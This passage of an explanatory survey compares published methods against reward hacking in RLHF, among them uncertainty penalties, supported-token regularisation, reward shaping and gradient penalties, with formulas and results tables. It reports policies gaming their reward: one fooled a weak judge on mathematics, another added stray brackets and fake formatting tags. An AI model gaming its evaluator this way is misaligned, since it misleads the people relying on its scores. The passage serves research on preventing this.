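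In the three-option simulation, the weighted penalty cut the chance of doing worse than choosing at random from 39 per cent under ordinary training to 0.15 per cent. The penalty makes bad outcomes rarer but doesn't necessarily improve the average outcome. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a simulation with 1,000 options in which the standard deviation of the true reward fell from 0.13 to 0.04 while its mean stayed at 4.64. The theory also assumes that each answer's error is independent of the others, which rules out smooth errors.

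### Measuring uncertainty with a single reward model

Ensembles are expensive, and they don't measure how far an answer is from the training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate this distance from the features in a single reward model's last layer. In the notation used earlier for features, their uncertainty is

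$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top M^{-1}\phi(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The sum runs over all answers in the training comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ depends on the dataset and on how cautious one wants to be. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a feature had the value 1 in 99 training answers. A new answer with the value 1 for that feature and 0 for all others has an uncertainty of $0.1b$. If the feature had never appeared in training, the uncertainty would be $b$.

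The training method AdvPO finds the plausible last-layer weights of the reward model that give the policy's answers the lowest score relative to a set of reference answers. It then trains the policy to improve its score under those weights. Because the same weights apply to all the policy's answers, AdvPO is less cautious than a method that picks the worst-case weights for each answer separately.

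This measure can detect that nobody has compared an answer containing a table, but it can miss a trend that stops holding. If length is the only feature, the score and the uncertainty both grow in proportion to it. The slope of the pessimistic score is then $w-b/\sqrt{M}$ at both 200 and 2,000 words, where $w$ is the original slope. Enough comparisons of short answers will make the pessimistic slope positive everywhere. A real 2,000-word answer would probably differ from the training data in other features too, and these could raise its uncertainty. But the theorem behind the measure assumes that a weighted sum of the features can represent the true reward up to a bounded error, and a false optimum may arise because no weighted sum can.

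### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to stop the policy from writing unfamiliar answers at all. They give the reward model a second output, $\pi_D(a\mid s)$, which predicts the next token $a$ of the answers in its training data, given the prompt plus the text so far, $s$. A token is supported if $\pi_D(a\mid s)>0$.

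Dai's group changes what PPO's second network learns to predict. The value $Q(s,a)$ of writing token $a$ becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_D(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A high proxy reward at the end of an unsupported answer no longer raises the value of the unsupported token, so it can't draw the policy towards that token. If the policy writes only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training.

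The researchers first tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. They paired answers from the policy during training with answers from the original model, then checked how often the reward model and a gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.91 per cent of pairs when the policy's answers were supported and 58.10 per cent when they were not. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. This is some of the most direct evidence that reward models fail on answers unlike their training data.

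They then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion. Gold reward kept rising at all three sizes, whereas it rose and then fell with most alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models. The policy also moved further from the reference policy without harm than it could under an ordinary KL penalty, so distance from the reference policy is a poor substitute for distance from the reward model's data.

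The support test needs a cut-off to separate supported tokens from unsupported ones, because a network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero. An answer can also be unfamiliar as a whole even if every token in it is ordinary, such as a 2,000-word answer made of plain sentences. If no training answer had more than 300 words, the network should predict that the text ends after 300 words, but this prediction may be unreliable because the network has never seen longer text. Dai and colleagues also assume that the reward model has learned the right preferences from its data, so their method would not have helped with user ratings that favoured flattery.

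### Limiting how much a high score can earn

Another approach leaves the false optimum where it is and makes the slope towards it shallower. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score with the probability that the answer beats a reference answer, averaged over $M$ reference answers $y_m$:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m)\big).$$

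If the reward model gives one point per hundred words and the reference answer has 300 words, going from 300 to 400 words raises the shaped reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 words raises it by only 0.0006. Longer answers still score higher, but a weak KL penalty is enough to outweigh such a small gain.

Shaping also makes overconfidence less dangerous. In the illustration where the true reward peaks at 2, doubling the scores from $0.8y$ to $1.6y$ moved the policy's mean from 2 to 4. With shaping that uses an answer of 0 as the reference, the KL coefficient has to be lowered to 0.014 for the original scores to bring the mean to 2 again. Doubling the scores then lowers the mean to about 1.8, because the shaped reward levels off sooner. The KL penalty is still necessary, because with a coefficient of 0.001 the original scores take the mean to 4.7 even with shaping, and the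 true reward there is −0.9.

Fu's group trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those of the starting model. In ordinary training, the win rate began to fall once the proxy reward passed about 6. With shaped rewards, the proxy reward stayed below that level and the final win rate was the highest of all the methods compared, by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 produced a similar proxy reward but a lower win rate.

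Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running average did not prevent overoptimisation, presumably because the average rises as the policy improves, which raises the ceiling too. Penalising large scores while training the reward model also failed. So did a shaping function that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, even though it had an upper limit.

The shallower slope may not explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards also make PPO's second network harder to train, so bounded rewards might help by making training more stable. Their claim that the sigmoid gives the lowest possible gradient variance among increasing functions between 0 and 1 is wrong as stated, since a sigmoid multiplied by 0.001 is also such a function and has a millionth of the variance. In standard GRPO, dividing by the spread within each group would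 undo part of the flattening, as it did with the flattened scores in the illustration.

### Discounting fragile advantages

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of answers whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different.

Their method starts with a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage $\hat A_j$ in the usual way. It then works out how far the reward model's last-layer weights would have to move to reverse the sign. Moving the weights by a distance $\tau$ can change the advantage by at most $\tau\,\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|$, where $\phi_j$ is the answer's feature vector and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average. The smallest move that can reverse the sign is therefore

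$$\Delta_j=\frac{|\hat A_j|}{\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|}.$$

Finally, the method multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. It sets $\varepsilon$ so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch has $\Delta_j<\varepsilon$, which makes the multiplier negative for those answers.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie 2 and 10 units from the group average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training therefore raises the probability of the first answer, though less strongly than usual, and lowers the probability of the second.

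How does this treat a smooth error? Since the score is a weighted sum of features, the advantage equals $\eta^\top(\phi_j-\bar\phi)$, where $\eta$ stands for the weights. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\Delta_j=\|\eta\|\,|\cos\theta_j|,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between $\eta$ and the answer's difference from the group average. The size of the difference cancels out. An answer that is unusual mainly in ways the score ignores gets a small $\Delta_j$, and the method discounts it. But if longer answers differ from the rest only in the direction in which the score rises, they all get the largest possible $\Delta_j$, whether they have 400 words or 2,000. The method would treat a clean false trend as completely reliable.

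The method still worked well in most of the experiments. On a summarisation task, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50 per cent during ordinary training but stayed near 60 per cent with the method. The gains were largest when the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. Gold reward collapsed with or without the method when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

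Ono and colleagues also tested three of the remedies above. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to human-written reference answers. TL;DR is the summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions. The policies are small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
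|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary (Dr. GRPO) | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Last-layer uncertainty (AdvPO) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Supported tokens only | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
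| Advantage sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse. Every remedy reduced the damage, but only advantage sign robustness left either policy more than one point above its starting level. On TL;DR, where ordinary training mostly succeeded, the remedies sometimes lowered performance. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training in all four cases, and restricting the policy to supported tokens lowered performance by 27 points with Qwen 3B but raised it by 11 with Qwen 1.5B.

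These comparisons somewhat favour the method in the last row. Its inventors ran them, and many of the results for the other methods come from a single training run. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total number of parameters equal, although larger ones did not help with Pythia 1B. The researchers also used the gold model's scores to choose every method's settings, which a developer who has only the proxy reward can't do.

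### Whether smoothing helps

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the proxy reward, and that training should steer them towards flat regions. This seems a strange remedy if smooth errors mislead policies most, but they reason that the true reward should not differ much between answers with nearly the same meaning. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it can differ by at most $L\delta$ between two answers a distance $\delta$ apart, so any larger gap in the proxy reward must be an error.

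They leave the reward model alone and change the policy's objective to

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\theta$ the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ the strength of the new penalty. The penalty is high where a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot.

On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy had a win rate of 26.3 per cent before reinforcement learning. Training raised it to 44.2 per cent without a penalty, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 59.2 per cent with the gradient penalty. The differences were larger on school mathematics, where a weak language model judged the answers and a smaller policy learned to fool it. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty, but rose to 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the gradient penalty. In a similar run, a still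 smaller policy added stray brackets and made-up formatting tags to fool the judge.

This is good evidence that sharp errors matter in practice, and it counts against any claim that only smooth ones do. But it doesn't show that smooth errors are harmless, because the gradient penalty hardly affects them. If the policy has a single parameter $m$, training on the new objective moves it at a rate of

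$$J'(m)\,\big(1-2\gamma J''(m)\big).$$

At the foot of a sharp peak, the slope increases quickly, so $J''$ is large and positive, and the penalty slows the policy or reverses it. On a straight trend, $J''$ is zero and the penalty has no effect. Where the trend levels off towards a plateau, $J''$ is negative and the penalty speeds the policy up. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this in their experiments.

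Smoothing the reward model itself is a different matter, and its effect depends on what one penalises. Take all the curves that fit the length comparisons equally well between 50 and 300 words. The one with the smallest total squared slope stays level after 300 words. The one with the smallest total squared curvature continues in a straight line, as a natural spline does in statistics. Both penalties count as smoothing, but the first flattens the false optimum and the second creates it. (Iterative data smoothing, despite its name, softens labels and penalises neither.)

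*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a smoothness penalty to a vision-language reward model. The penalty discourages changes in reward that are out of proportion to the changes in state over a short run of consecutive states. The paper reports that this helps in a range of environments, particularly where states close to the goal really are better. The smooth trend is correct in such tasks, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where the trend reverses. It isn't clear that any smoothness penalty on a text reward model has raised true reward.

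Smoothing makes more sense in design optimisation, where a program searches for a molecule or robot shape with a high learned score by following the score's gradient. This search does no averaging, so errors that vary rapidly between similar designs can mislead it. In 2021, Yu and colleagues proposed robust model adaptation (RoMA), which trains the learned score to be locally smooth and then adjusts it around the designs under consideration.

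Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in the same year, instead lower the score wherever the search is heading. Starting from known designs $x$, they take several steps up the gradient of the learned score $f$ to reach new designs $x'$. They then add

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x')]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big)$$

to the usual prediction error when training $f$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. This penalty doesn't depend on the shape of the error. In the length example, a search that climbs from 300 words towards 600 would bring down the scores of the longer answers and leave a peak near the data. The disadvantage is that the penalty also lowers the scores of new designs that really are better.

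### New comparisons on the policy's own answers

Another remedy is to collect human comparisons of the policy's current answers, which the remedies so far do without, and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues trace this approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and note that it can be costly.

A small number of comparisons may be enough if they cover the right range. Suppose people prefer a 300-word answer to a 400-word one 62 per cent of the time. About 70 comparisons between answers of these lengths would put the result two standard errors from an even split. This would be fairly good evidence that the trend has reversed, whereas the 4,700 comparisons of shorter answers contained no information about it.

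The reward model must also be flexible enough to fit the new comparisons. If it can fit only a straight line, adding those 70 comparisons to the original 4,700 lowers its slope from 0.49 to 0.47 points per hundred words, and it still scores longer answers higher. If it can fit a bend, its score can rise with length up to 300 words and fall after that. Extra capacity here helps remove a smooth error, which fits the finding that larger reward models are usually safer.

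In Razin and colleagues' experiment, comparisons of the policy's own answers made the reward model about 7 percentage points more accurate on such answers. This measures the benefit only partly, because the answers came from the policy before reinforcement learning, and a false optimum may appear only later. More comparisons of the starting model's answers are no substitute for comparisons of later answers. When Ono and colleagues increased the number of pairs from the starting model beyond about a million, the reward model overfitted and the policies became worse.

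The method needs new labels, because retraining without them, as in the Real-Time Aligned Reward Model, can strengthen existing errors. Even with human labels, each round of comparisons covers only the answers the policy gives at the time. If training then moves the policy to 600-word answers, or to a new habit such as writing in lists, the reward model extrapolates again until annotators compare those answers too.
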